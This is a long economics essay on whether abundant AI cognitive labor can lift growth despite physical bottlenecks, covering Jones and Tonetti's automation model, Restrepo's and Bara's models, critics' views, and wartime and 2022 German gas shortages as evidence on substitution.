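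The rise in investment in computers seems to conflict with their shrinking share of income. Epoch AI found that American investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking equipment reached 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

The two figures differ mostly because the income share measures what all existing computers earn in a year, while investment measures what firms spend on new equipment that they expect to earn money later. A company that buys $100 million of chips with a five-year life must earn about $26 million a year from them to make a 10 percent return. The investment figures include the full $100 million in the first year, when the company has earned at most $26 million from the chips. If the company buys the same amount every year, it will eventually earn about $132 million a year from its chips, provided there is enough demand.

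The figures also cover different equipment and different years. Epoch AI counted only computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend, to isolate the AI boom, and added networking equipment and data center construction. The income share covers all computers in private business, but it misses the latest part of the boom because Jones and Tonetti took it from statistics published in 2024. Much of the new equipment is also imported. Spending on imported chips counts as American investment, but the income from making them goes largely to other countries.

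The doubling of investment is therefore evidence of what investors expect, and they could be wrong. Computers' share of income also rose in the late 1990s before declining. If that share rose well above 4.3 percent and stayed there while the price of computing kept falling, that would be much stronger evidence that cheap thinking can replace other inputs.

### If thinking became the fast sector

Cheap cognitive labor would change which activities have slow productivity growth. Several of Baumol's slow services, including college teaching and much of medicine, consist largely of explaining, diagnosing and deciding, so productivity in parts of them could start to grow quickly. In manufacturing, his main example of a sector with fast productivity growth, design and planning would speed up, but machining and assembly would still depend on machines and manual labor.

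Moravec's paradox gives a rough idea of which tasks would remain slow. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and tasks people find hard tend to be easy for them. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to evolution, which had millions of years to perfect human walking, dexterity and vision but never selected for skill at chess. Plumbing, nursing, building, cooking and repairs would therefore probably be in the slow sector at first, but as with retailing, they might not stay there as robots improved.

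Other activities would stay slow even with perfect robots, because customers want a person to do them. Jones mentions the arts, music and sports. The size of this group is hard to estimate, because until recently customers couldn't get the service without the person. Baumol believed that nothing could replace the personal attention of a physician. Once an AI system can make the diagnosis, it will become clearer how many patients were paying for that attention.

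In Baumol's model, an orchestra has to raise its pay because its musicians could work in a factory instead. If AI did all the cognitive work, the fast-growing sector would no longer compete for workers. Nursing and repairs would still become more expensive relative to cognitive services, because their supply would grow much less. But consumer demand would now determine how much their relative prices rose.

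Suppose the two sectors start out equal, and cognitive output then grows a hundredfold while slow output stays the same. The relative price of the slow output rises tenfold if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2, and 10,000-fold if it is 0.5. In the second case, nearly all spending goes to the work AI can't do.

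## How much would unlimited cognitive work add while other tasks stayed slow?

AI could make people much richer even if they end up spending almost nothing on its work. Jones and Tonetti calculate the size of that gain under the extreme assumption that some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else in the economy changes.

They sort all tasks into a slow group, with output X₁, and a fast group, with output X₂. The CES formula combines the two groups, with the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks below 1:

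$$Y^{\rho} = a_1X_1^{\rho} + a_2X_2^{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma} < 0$$

In a competitive market, each group's share of total cost equals its term on the right divided by Y^ρ. If the fast group's cost share is s, the slow group's term is (1 − s)Y^ρ. Now let X₂ grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, the fast group's term shrinks to zero and only the slow group's term remains. The new output, Y′, therefore satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ, which gives

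$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

This ceiling depends only on what the fast tasks cost today and on σ. The table shows it for software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and for all cognitive labor, which Jones and Tonetti estimate makes up a third.

| σ between tasks | Exponent σ/(1−σ) | Output with unlimited software (s = 2%) | Output with unlimited cognitive labor (s = 1/3) |
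|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.20 times | 38 times |

A gain of 19 percent equals about nine years of growth at 2 percent a year. Most of that gain would not require infinite productivity, because at a σ of 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks would raise total output by 14 percent.

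The exponent grows very fast as σ approaches 1. Raising σ from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the ceiling for cognitive labor from 38 times today's output to more than 2,000 times, and at σ = 1 there is no ceiling. The formula's results are therefore only as reliable as the estimate of σ, which comes mostly from studies of labor and capital, not of individual tasks.

The cost share, s, is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti assume, rather than estimate, that half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP pays for cognitive work. If cognitive work is 64 percent of labor, as Growiec and colleagues estimated, s is about 43 percent and the gain at a σ of 0.3 is 27 percent.

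In a later article, Jones assumed that cognitive labor makes up a larger share of the economy's inputs. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that share is 50 percent, yet replacing all cognitive labor still raises GDP by only 19 percent. With that share, the formula gives a gain of 35 percent at a σ of 0.3, but 19 percent at a σ of 0.2. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper does use 0.2, so the lower σ offsets the larger share.

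Such a low σ leaves out firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines, so s has to account for it by growing as AI takes on new tasks. A calculation that keeps both numbers fixed covers only the effect of AI when it first becomes free, before anyone has found a new use for it.

### When freed workers take up the remaining tasks

"Nothing else changes" also means that everyone whose work AI has taken over stays idle. Suppose instead that people start out doing every task in an economy, are equally productive at all of them and divide their time evenly. Machines with infinite productivity then take over 95 percent of the tasks, and people keep the other 5 percent.

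If the output of the human tasks stays fixed, the ceiling formula with s = 95% and a σ of 0.3 gives a 3.6-fold rise. But the people who used to do all the tasks can now crowd into a twentieth of them, so each of these tasks gets 20 times as much labor. These tasks are the only remaining limit, so 20 times as much of them means 20 times as much output. The total rise is about 72-fold. If people keep a fraction h of the tasks, the gain is

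$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)} \times \frac{1}{h} = \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

| σ between tasks | Output of human tasks stays fixed | Freed workers move into human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Damon Binder argues in his AI Frontiers essay on an industrial explosion that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. His figure matches the top row, where tasks combine only in fixed proportions, so he is assuming the least favorable σ possible. In that row, output would not rise at all unless people changed jobs.

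Other parts of this calculation raise the estimate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023 and earned 42 percent of the income. If people go from doing 19 percent of all tasks to doing 5 percent, they can put only 3.8 times as much labor into each remaining task. At a σ of 0.3, output would then rise about 8.5-fold from today's level, not 72-fold. Binder's 20-fold figure still holds if people keep a twentieth of the tasks they do now, rather than a twentieth of all tasks.

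People also can't switch jobs as easily as the formula implies. A lawyer who retrains as an electrician may never be as good as someone who chose the trade at 18. If everyone who moved were half as productive as the people already doing the remaining tasks, the 72-fold gain would shrink to about 38-fold. That is still an enormous gain, so imperfect retraining isn't enough on its own to support the bottleneck argument.

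A shortage of machines is a much bigger obstacle. The 20-fold and 72-fold gains assume that machines can do an unlimited amount of every task they take over, including smelting, machining and hauling. Suppose instead that AI makes only cognitive work unlimited, and that today's costs divide equally among cognitive labor, manual labor and machines. At a σ of 0.3, output would rise 19 percent if cognitive workers didn't change jobs. If they all moved into manual work, doubling the supply of manual labor, output would rise 48 percent. Even with unlimited manual labor, it would rise only 60 percent, because the supply of machines would be unchanged.

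People can do only some of a machine's work by hand. They can dig a trench with shovels, but no number of people with hand tools can etch a chip or roll a steel beam. Jones and Tonetti's model also allows any unit of capital to move to any task, whereas in practice a data center cannot become a blast furnace. Its owners can only build a furnace later, with the data center's income. Binder accepts this limit for the early years, when robots and the machine tools needed to build them would both be scarce.

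### Where past growth came from

The ceiling formula describes a single jump. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, instead treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. In the paper's model, machines take over more tasks at an assumed rate, but neither people nor machines ever get better at a given task.

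Growth can nevertheless continue forever. Suppose machines take over a steady fraction, x, of the remaining human tasks each year. People then crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and output per person grows in the long run at a rate of x/(1 − σ). If x is 1.7 percent and σ is 0.3, growth is about 2.4 percent a year. The economy always has a bottleneck, but it keeps getting smaller. Growth could even explode if AI took over every task in making goods and finding new ideas.

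Jones and Tonetti added machines that improve over time and used the model to account for American growth since 1950. In their version, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. A firm that replaces a typist with a computer gains only in later years, as the computer improves relative to the typist.

Total factor productivity therefore grows at a rate of

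$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_0 + s_K\,d$$

Here d is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, s_K is capital's share of income, and g₀ is all other progress, including people's own improvement. Productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, with a capital share of 0.35. Jones and Tonetti conclude in their March 2026 draft that g₀ was at most −0.1 percent and d at least 3.6 percentage points. On these figures, nearly all of this growth came from using machines that improved quickly.

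The draft also includes a counterfactual in which machines kept improving but took over no more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have become very good at the third of tasks already automated in 1950, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further progress on them hardly mattered. The computer's falling share of income reflects the same effect on a smaller scale.

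These results depend heavily on x, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, the share of automated tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the account of past growth largely fails. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87 to 57 percent, while raising it to 0.5 increases the loss to 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen without further automation.

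The bounds also require firms to have automated the tasks with above-average labor costs first. Moravec's paradox makes this plausible, since the tasks people do slowly and expensively tend to suit machines, but Jones and Tonetti leave testing it to later research. Their January draft put the machines' lead at 5 points or more across the sectors, compared with 3 in March, so even the main finding has changed a good deal.

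### Two speeds and three endings

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They call this loop a flywheel. In their slow simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the fast one, the gap is 9.5 points a year throughout the economy, as in the computer industry.

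At the slow speed, the loop takes a lifetime to have a noticeable effect. In the March draft, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with steady 2 percent growth. In the slides for Jones's May talk, the figure is 15 percent, and growth rises from 2 to about 3 percent a year only toward the end of the century.

At the fast speed, the May slides show growth of 7.3 percent a year in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times the trend. That simulation starts with growth of 4.7 percent in 2020, more than twice the country's long-run rate, so its dates are too early as a forecast for an economy where such rapid automation hasn't begun.

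In the long run, the outcome depends on what happens to the last tasks that humans do. History is no guide to this, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

| What happens to the last human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| They shrink toward zero but never vanish | Settles near 38% | Accelerates for a very long time |
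| People keep 3% of all tasks forever | Falls to zero | Slows to about 0.5% a year |

At the slow speed, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 at the fast speed unless people keep doing some essential tasks permanently. Infinite income is impossible, so the economy would run into some limit that the model omits, such as energy or land.

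The economy would become very rich even in the ending with permanent human tasks. With a σ of 0.3 and today's labor concentrated in 3 percent of the tasks, output would be about 18 times its current level, even if people got no better at their own work. Nearly all of the income would go to workers, because only their work would still be scarce.

The 0.5 percent is the annual rate at which people get better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti chose it by introspection, to fit the slow improvement they infer from the data. They suggest that today's college graduate, without a computer, is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. If people improved by 2 percent a year instead, growth in this ending would settle at about 2 percent, the same as today.

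Whether the loop eventually runs away depends on its strength, Φ, for which the draft gives an approximate formula:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_{\text{people}} + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

The numerator adds people's own improvement to the growth that comes from automation. The term g_Y is the current growth rate of GDP, about 3 percent including population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes even if the population doesn't grow. Φ is about 2 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, where growth settles at 19 percent a year after a very long time.

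Under the approximate formula, an automation rate of 1.8 percent a year instead of 1.7 would be enough to bring Φ above 1. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether growth would eventually explode if past trends continued. Its results for the next few decades are more robust, because the feedback loop accelerates slowly when Φ is only slightly above 1.

Jones also argues for caution on historical grounds. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet did not lift American growth above 2 percent a year for long. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might be the next in the series. The slow simulation is based on this view of AI as one more wave of ordinary automation, which is the premise critics mainly dispute.

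### Is AI just more automation?

Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognized all its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas companies in a real economy would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. If rewiring old buildings were the last expensive step in construction, a robot that could do it would be very valuable.

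Jones and Tonetti could answer that this incentive isn't new. Inventors have profited from replacing expensive workers throughout the past seventy years, and the measured rate of automation already includes the results. But that rate includes only the research that was worth paying human engineers to do. If cognitive labor were cheap, a firm could afford to work on automating thousands of small tasks that never justified an engineer's salary, so the past rate may be a poor guide to future automation.

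Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do a task, alongside people and machines. Investment could increase their number much faster than the human population grows, which would relieve the main drag on growth in the simulations. In the existing model, a digital worker is a machine that does a person's task, so Jones and Tonetti could represent digital workers by letting machines improve suddenly at many tasks at once. How much digital workers would help depends on which tasks they can do. If they can do only cognitive ones, the ceiling formula still applies and physical tasks become the bottleneck.

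Coey also points out that in the model either a person or a machine does each task, and better machines never make people faster at the tasks they keep. This objection seems harder to answer. A nurse or an electrician who gets good advice from an AI system on the job may well become faster, which would strengthen the weak link without automating it. Coey adds that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve AI separately from everything else, and that AI may raise the productivity of research itself. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

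Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, disagrees mainly about speed. Jones's fast simulation has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, while McCluskey expects at least 30 percent. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He thinks that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, and that its progress on cognitive tests will carry over to robots, whose remaining problems he sees as mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

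The historical data can't refute this, because they end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, but they do show how far McCluskey's prediction departs from past rates. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the share left to people halves in about 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it halves in 16. For that share to fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2035, machines would have to take over about 25 percent of the remaining tasks each year, six times the computer industry's rate. Given the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, such a pace is credible for cognitive tasks, but it is much less credible for physical tasks, which also require building robots.

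McCluskey believes his assumptions would produce his growth rates if Jones put them into the model. He is probably right, so the two disagree about when robots will arrive, not about how weak links work. McCluskey adds that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. This goes too far, because σ also determines how much a shortage of machines or energy would hold back an economy without workers, and McCluskey himself expects energy to be one of the limits after 2030.

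### If computing power could do all essential work

The fullest version of the optimistic case comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. It starts from two premises. AI can do any work that people do, given enough computing power, and the amount of computing power grows without limit. The quantity of each kind of work is then

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where L is human labor, Q is computing power and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labor. A high α might mean that a task is difficult or that customers prefer a person, but Restrepo assumes that it is always finite. Even the warmth of a human therapist has its price in computing power, because a patient might prefer a tireless team of artificial experts.

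Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work also keeps growing or becomes infinitely valuable. Energy production, logistics and the upkeep of infrastructure are likely examples. Other work, such as the arts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it.

In such an economy, computing power eventually takes over a part of every bottleneck. This may seem to conflict with the idea of comparative advantage, by which people and AI should each specialize in what they do relatively best. But if people alone did some bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the task would become more and more valuable. At some point it would be worth the computing power to do it with AI, however inefficiently. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

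$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. People and computing power now add to each other instead of multiplying, even if the original tasks were strong complements. Output grows as fast as computing power does, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker is still worth the computing power needed to do the same work. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before if labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If AI also competes with people for land or energy, total wages could fall. When AI does science as well, growth speeds up, but it explodes only if computing power does.

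The result doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti. Restrepo assumes that machines eventually take over every essential task, and in that case the bottleneck stops limiting growth in their model too. His treatment of physical work matters most for the bottleneck argument. He assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task needs, and where necessary he reinterprets Q as a bundle of computing power and energy. But a blast furnace or an excavator is neither, and the model has no separate stock of such machines that could run short. It shows what follows once AI can do physical work and the equipment is available, but not how long that would take.

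It could take a while for computing power to outgrow human labor, even for thinking. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computing capacity and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ for a human brain. That would be enough for only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The Epoch AI estimate of at least 33 million simultaneous agents by the end of 2027 suggests that doing a person's job takes far less computation than matching a brain, at least for the jobs that agents can do. The comparison with brains is therefore a poor guide to timing.

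*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one premise of Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks need much more computing power than cognitive ones, and that for some physical tasks no amount is enough. It sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical work to 1, so each keeps a constant share of income. People who do the irreplaceable physical work then earn the physical share forever, in contrast to Restrepo's result.

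In this version, if physical work has half the weight and its supply stays fixed, output grows at half the rate of computing power. Output has no ceiling because Bara sets σ = 1, without giving evidence for that choice. If σ were below 1, output would approach a ceiling, and nearly all income would go to the people doing physical work.

In a numerical example, Bara supposes that a physical task needs ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one. With computing power growing 22 percent a year, AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92 years. These dates are unreliable. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI capacity as 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² per year. With this corrected, AI would take over the physical task in about year 6. The example also has only half a million full-time workers. With three billion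 workers as well, the corrected date would be around year 49.

Both corrections concern computing power, which may not be what limits physical work. Binder points out that factories have had strong, precise robot arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program each motion in advance because the arms could not see or think. If the arms lack only better control, AI supplies it, and the remaining constraint is the number of robots. A long-lasting gap between cognitive and physical work would require another cause, such as robot hands that wear out too quickly or tasks too varied for robots to learn at a reasonable cost.

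## What happened when producers lost an essential input?

A bombing campaign or an embargo can deprive an industry of an essential input within weeks. Producers' responses are some of the best evidence on whether ingenuity can replace a missing material or machine. Output has often fallen much less than experts predicted, but largely because producers drew on stocks, bought abroad, used idle machines and gave up less important products. Redesign also helped, though the records seldom show how much.

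### German ball bearings, 1943

In 1943, plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball and roller bearings, which reduce friction on turning shafts in aircraft, tanks and other machinery. American bombers attacked the plants on August 17. In September the plants produced 35 percent as much as before the raid, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The Americans attacked again on October 14, lost more than 60 aircraft and did not return for four months. Bearing production did not recover to its old level until the autumn of 1944, yet the survey's investigators found no evidence that the raids had measurably reduced essential war production.

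*The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Correll, 2010) gives a smaller drop of 38 percent, taken from the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. Both figures could be right if Speer's covers all of Germany. Schweinfurt made between half and two thirds of Germany's bearings, so a 65 percent fall there would have cut the national total by 33 to 43 percent.

Stocks probably made up much of the shortfall at first. Speer recalled that they covered only six to eight weeks. If he meant weeks of normal use, they could have filled a 38 percent gap for about four or five months. The bombs had damaged buildings more than machine tools, and German industry had plenty of idle machinery because many factories worked a single shift. A new official with first claim on men and materials spread production over many sites. Engineers also redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings, but the United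 States Strategic Bombing Survey doesn't estimate how much this saved.

The economist Mancur Olson gave redesign more of the credit. As the economics site VoxEU recounts, Olson argued in 1962 that much German equipment contained ball bearings where plain ones would have worked as well. Engineers could switch those uses to plain bearings and keep the remaining ball bearings for machines that needed them. Thought replaced a physical input here, but this was possible because earlier designers had used ball bearings so freely, and engineers can remove that kind of waste only once.

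Speer said that no weapon went unbuilt for lack of bearings, but he believed the Allies could have paralyzed arms production if they had kept attacking.

### When the bombers kept coming back

The Allies kept attacking Germany's synthetic fuel plants, which made nearly all of its aviation gasoline. When the attacks began in May 1944, these plants were producing an average of 310,000 tons of fuel a month. They produced 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. As many as 350,000 men worked on repairs and new sites, but the plants were too large and complex to split up easily. Repair crews restarted Leuna, the biggest plant, again and again, sometimes within days. Its output still averaged only 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

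Germany's fuel stocks were nearly gone after six months. Early in 1945, the German army massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks ran out of gasoline.

The same plants made nitrogen, which Germany needed for both fertilizer and explosives. By the end of 1944, monthly nitrogen production had fallen from about 75,000 to 20,000 tons. The government protected ammunition production by taking nitrogen from farmers, who had received 54 percent of the supply a year earlier. Once there was no more to take from farmers, munitions makers had to add rock salt to the explosive in their shells to make it go further.

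Germany lost roughly two fifths of its bearings for a limited time, but it lost more than 90 percent of its synthetic fuel, and bombing reversed each recovery. Producers can usually give up some uses of an input, starting with those that matter least. Because the two losses differed so much in size and duration, the comparison doesn't by itself show that fuel was harder to replace than bearings.

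### Essential uses rather than essential goods

Britain depended heavily on imported food, yet it avoided famine in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. Olson argued in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) that this was possible because only some uses of a good are essential. In a rich country, much of the food supply goes to luxuries that people can give up without going hungry.

VoxEU's figures for the Second World War support him. Before the war, imports provided nearly two thirds of Britain's calories. By 1942, imported food was arriving at half the rate of the war's first nine months, but calories per person had hardly changed, and the government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. British farmers produced much more food, though not enough to replace the lost imports. The rest of the gap presumably closed because ships carried food with more calories per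 ton and people ate plainer meals. Some poorer countries that had grown nearly all their own food did worse, partly because they had fewer luxuries to give up.

The argument also applies to machines. A country short of machine tools can stop making yachts and use the tools for something more urgent. But success in Olson's cases meant maintaining the supply of whatever the government wanted most, which was weapons in Germany and calories in Britain. Tank production can hold steady while the output of everything else falls sharply. We need a case with good figures for the whole economy to learn how much a shortage reduces total output.

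### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia when Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that losing this gas could destroy the economy. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6 to 12 percent.

In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) predicted a loss of 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP. Their main model, which traced supplies between industries and countries, gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 percent. They distrusted such a low figure, so they also used a simple CES formula with a σ of 0.1 between gas and all other inputs. That was well below published estimates, which went up to 0.5 for heat in British factories. With 30 percent less gas, the formula gave a loss of 2.2 percent.

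The table applies this formula to an economy that, like Germany, spends about 1 percent of its income on gas.

| σ between gas and all other inputs | Output lost if gas use falls 20% | Output lost if gas use falls 30% | Output lost if gas use falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

If σ is zero, losing a fifth of the gas idles a fifth of all workers and machines. Even a tiny σ prevents most of that damage when the loss is moderate, because the economy can afford to pay several times the old price for such a small input. But this protection shrinks quickly as the loss grows. With 30 percent less gas, a σ of 0.05 produces a downturn close to the most alarming forecasts, while a σ of 0.1 produces an ordinary recession. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledged that σ is hard to measure for changes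 this large.

Russia cut gas deliveries sharply in June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. German GDP still grew almost 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) concluded in *The Power of Substitution* that the forecast had been about right. Moll and Schularick had helped write *What if?*, so they were assessing their own prediction, but the collapse clearly didn't happen.

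The result is a weaker test of σ than it seems, because the shock was smaller than Bachmann and colleagues had assumed. They expected extra imports to replace only 5 percent of German gas consumption, but between July 2022 and March 2023, countries such as Norway and the United States supplied an additional 33 percent. They also expected power stations to free up a lot of gas by switching to coal, but gas use for electricity fell only 2 percent, partly because French nuclear plants and European dams produced less power than usual. These two errors partly canceled out, and Germany had to manage with 20 percent less gas instead of the assumed 30 percent. With a 20 percent cut, any σ of 0.05 or more gives a tolerable loss.

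Moll and colleagues report that gas rose from about 1 to 4 percent of national spending. In the CES formula, that rise and a 20 percent fall in use imply a σ of about 0.14. This estimate is rough and perhaps too low, because the 4 percent was a peak and many households had contracts that protected them from the new prices for months.

GDP also leaves out part of the cost. When imported gas becomes more expensive, a country can produce as much as before and still be poorer, because it has to give up more of its output to pay for the gas.

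### Making the same goods with less gas, or making them elsewhere

German industry used 26 percent less gas than in earlier years. Output fell by almost 20 percent in the energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, paper and metals, and only slightly in the others. The energy-intensive industries make up about a sixth of industrial production, so their losses reduced total industrial production by about 3 percent. If σ had been zero throughout the economy, the total would have fallen by about as much as gas use did.

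Some firms did change their methods. Moll and colleagues collected 36 examples of adaptation. In one, a glassmaker converted its furnaces from gas to oil. BASF made much less ammonia, which requires a lot of gas, at its main German site. It replaced the lost output with ammonia from its plants abroad, including in the United States, and from other producers. Its German customers could carry on as before, but making the replacement ammonia still took gas. Moll and colleagues had no figures for each industry's gas use, so could not tell how much of the 26 percent came from better methods and how much from lower production.

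A single country can import what it lacks, but if the whole world is short of machines, it has nowhere to import them from. Gas was also a very small share of costs, while physical capital earns about a third of income. If σ is 0.1, losing 20 percent of an input with that large a share would reduce output by 12 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for gas. The German case is good evidence that economies rarely work in fixed proportions, but much weaker evidence that they could get by with few machines.

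Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast was right but argues that good policy was essential, because such models assume that people still respond to prices. Germany gave most of its help with gas bills as credits based on past consumption. If the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year got 1,040 euros off its bill but still saved the full 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it didn't use. A price cap of 12 cents would have cut that incentive by more than half.

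### Parts that fit only one design

In the short run, producers may find almost no substitute for a lost input. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down factories in Japan. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar found that in the following months, the output of Japanese companies' American operations fell roughly one for one with their imports from Japan. This implies a σ near zero between those imports and other inputs.

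A gearbox made for one car doesn't fit another, whereas Norwegian gas burns much like Russian gas. The companies also had reason to expect that their Japanese suppliers would recover within months, and a redesign might not have been ready before then. σ may therefore be low after a brief disruption partly because substitution wasn't worthwhile, even if engineers could have managed it.

The chip shortage of 2021 lasted longer. That September, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of it, nearly a tenth of normal production. Many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars, but a car was useless without them. Carmakers couldn't quickly get more by paying more, because chip factories were busy and new ones take years to build. As Olson would have predicted, some carmakers gave up less essential uses of chips. General Motors,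 for example, sold some vehicles without heated seats.

Tesla relied more on engineering. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in July 2021 that the company had switched to alternative chips and rewritten the software for them within weeks. Tesla's deliveries rose 87 percent that year, though it was also expanding its factories. Musk had an interest in making the switch sound impressive, but it is a rare case of cognitive labor making up for a missing part so quickly. The change was quick because much of the redesign was software and Tesla could find other chips to buy. If every carmaker had done the same, they would soon have been competing for those chips too.

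### Fixed proportions in one design, flexible ones across many

These cases make more sense if we distinguish using a design from choosing one. A finished car needs a fixed number of chips, and a furnace built for gas won't burn oil. Charles Jones based *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005) on this distinction. In his model, engineers choose among all the techniques they have discovered.

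Let M be the scarce input and X everything else. A design produces b units of output per unit of M and a units per unit of X. It needs both, so its output is the smaller of bM and aX, and σ within the design is zero. Suppose good designs are rare in a particular way. The chance that a new design reaches a given b falls in proportion to b to the power −β, and the chance that it reaches a given a falls in proportion to a to the power −α. If the two chances are independent, the best of N designs produces approximately

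$$Y \propto \left(N\,M^{\beta}X^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

This is a CES function with a σ of 1 between M and X, although σ is zero within each design. If M's exponent, β/(α + β), is one third, losing half of M cuts output by 50 percent while firms keep the old design, but by only 21 percent once they have switched to the best available design.

The formula also lets cognitive labor raise output by increasing N, the number of designs that firms can choose from. Each design still needs its machines, but firms with more designs to choose from can find ones that need fewer machines. If α + β is 5, firms could make up for losing half of M with about 3.2 times as many designs. A thousandfold increase in N would raise output about fourfold with no additional M or X.

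The result assumes that a better design always exists and is only harder to find. This may be reasonable for the amount of machining a product needs, but it fails where physics sets a limit, such as on how much steel a ton of scrap can yield. The power law is also a convenient assumption about designs no one has found yet, so the formula doesn't show that σ will reach 1.

An engineer and an economist can disagree about the same factory because the engineer looks at a single plant, which stops without gas, while the economist also considers other plants, products and suppliers, and the designs that firms will adopt later. Moll and colleagues make this point about the German debate, in which industry leaders may have been right about individual processes but wrong about the economy.

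### How much of a redesign is thinking?

Abundant cognitive labor could help most where a shortage calls for many small changes. Finding every German machine that could run on plain bearings meant examining one design after another. AI systems could examine thousands of designs at once, and could do so before a shortage begins. Few firms now pay engineers to prepare an alternative for every part they buy, because most of those parts will never run short. If cognitive labor were nearly free, a carmaker could keep a second and third design for each component on file.

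Other shortages require changes to only a few products. Moll and colleagues cite research finding that about 300 products account for 90 percent of the gas German industry uses. Engineers may already know how to make many of them with less gas, in which case producers would be waiting for new equipment.

Suppose a redesign takes a year, with three months for calculations and drawings and nine for testing, tooling and construction. Doing the calculations and drawings instantly would save only a quarter of the time, unless it also shortened the physical steps.

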